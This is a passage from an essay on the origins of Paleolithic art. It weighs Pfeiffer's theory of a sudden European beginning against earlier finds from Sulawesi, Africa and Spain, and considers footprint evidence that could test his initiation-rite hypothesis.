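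The African finds are less decisive than their ages suggest. Ochre has practical uses, such as in glue, and a zigzag doesn't depict anything. Dissanayake herself doubts that every early mark was a symbol. The Indonesian pictures are stronger evidence against a European explosion, because they are the kind of art Pfeiffer was trying to explain. The oldest is also some 20,000 years older than the Upper Paleolithic.

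Even the previous record, rock art in Spain that The Art Newspaper (2026) attributes to Neanderthals, fits poorly with his argument. Some archaeologists dispute the Spanish dates, but if the dates are right, someone was marking cave walls in Europe before modern humans settled there.

Pfeiffer was therefore wrong about a sudden beginning in Europe, though he could not have known it in 1982. Chauvet was discovered only in 1994. The beginning may also have looked sudden partly because paint lasts for tens of thousands of years in a deep cave but not on skin or wood, and because archaeologists had searched France and Spain far more thoroughly than Indonesia.

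Art in Europe did change later, however. In *The Origins of Human Visual Culture*, Pettitt finds that Neanderthals and modern humans made non-figurative images for a very long time before pictures of prey animals became dominant, less than 30,000 years ago. The causes Pfeiffer proposed might help explain that change, though they cannot explain the beginning of art.

The art on Sulawesi is also hard to explain by the causes he proposed. According to Griffith University, where some of the discoverers work, the island's artistic tradition goes back to the earliest period of human occupation. The first people to reach an island are unlikely to have been short of room, so population pressure looks like a poor explanation for their hand stencils, although nobody has measured how many people lived there. The settlers may have brought the practice with them.

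The new dates are much less of a problem for the idea that pictures helped people to remember and teach, because a picture can serve as a reminder whatever its age, in Indonesia as well as in France. Bednarik (2014) treats ancient marks as "externalised memory traces", which is close to Pfeiffer's idea but does not depend on a European explosion. The scene with the pig may also support the idea, since its discoverers think it tells a story, and stories are a good way to pass on knowledge.

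None of this shows that adults led children to hidden pictures in order to teach them. People painted at Liang Metanduno for at least 35,000 years, so they may well have taught one another to make stencils, but that doesn't show they used stencils to teach anything else. The best evidence for Pfeiffer's initiation rites would be footprints in the European caves. Tracks of several children of about the same age, walking with adults to a hidden picture and back on a single visit, would fit his theory well, whereas scattered tracks from many visits, without adults, would fit Guthrie's better.
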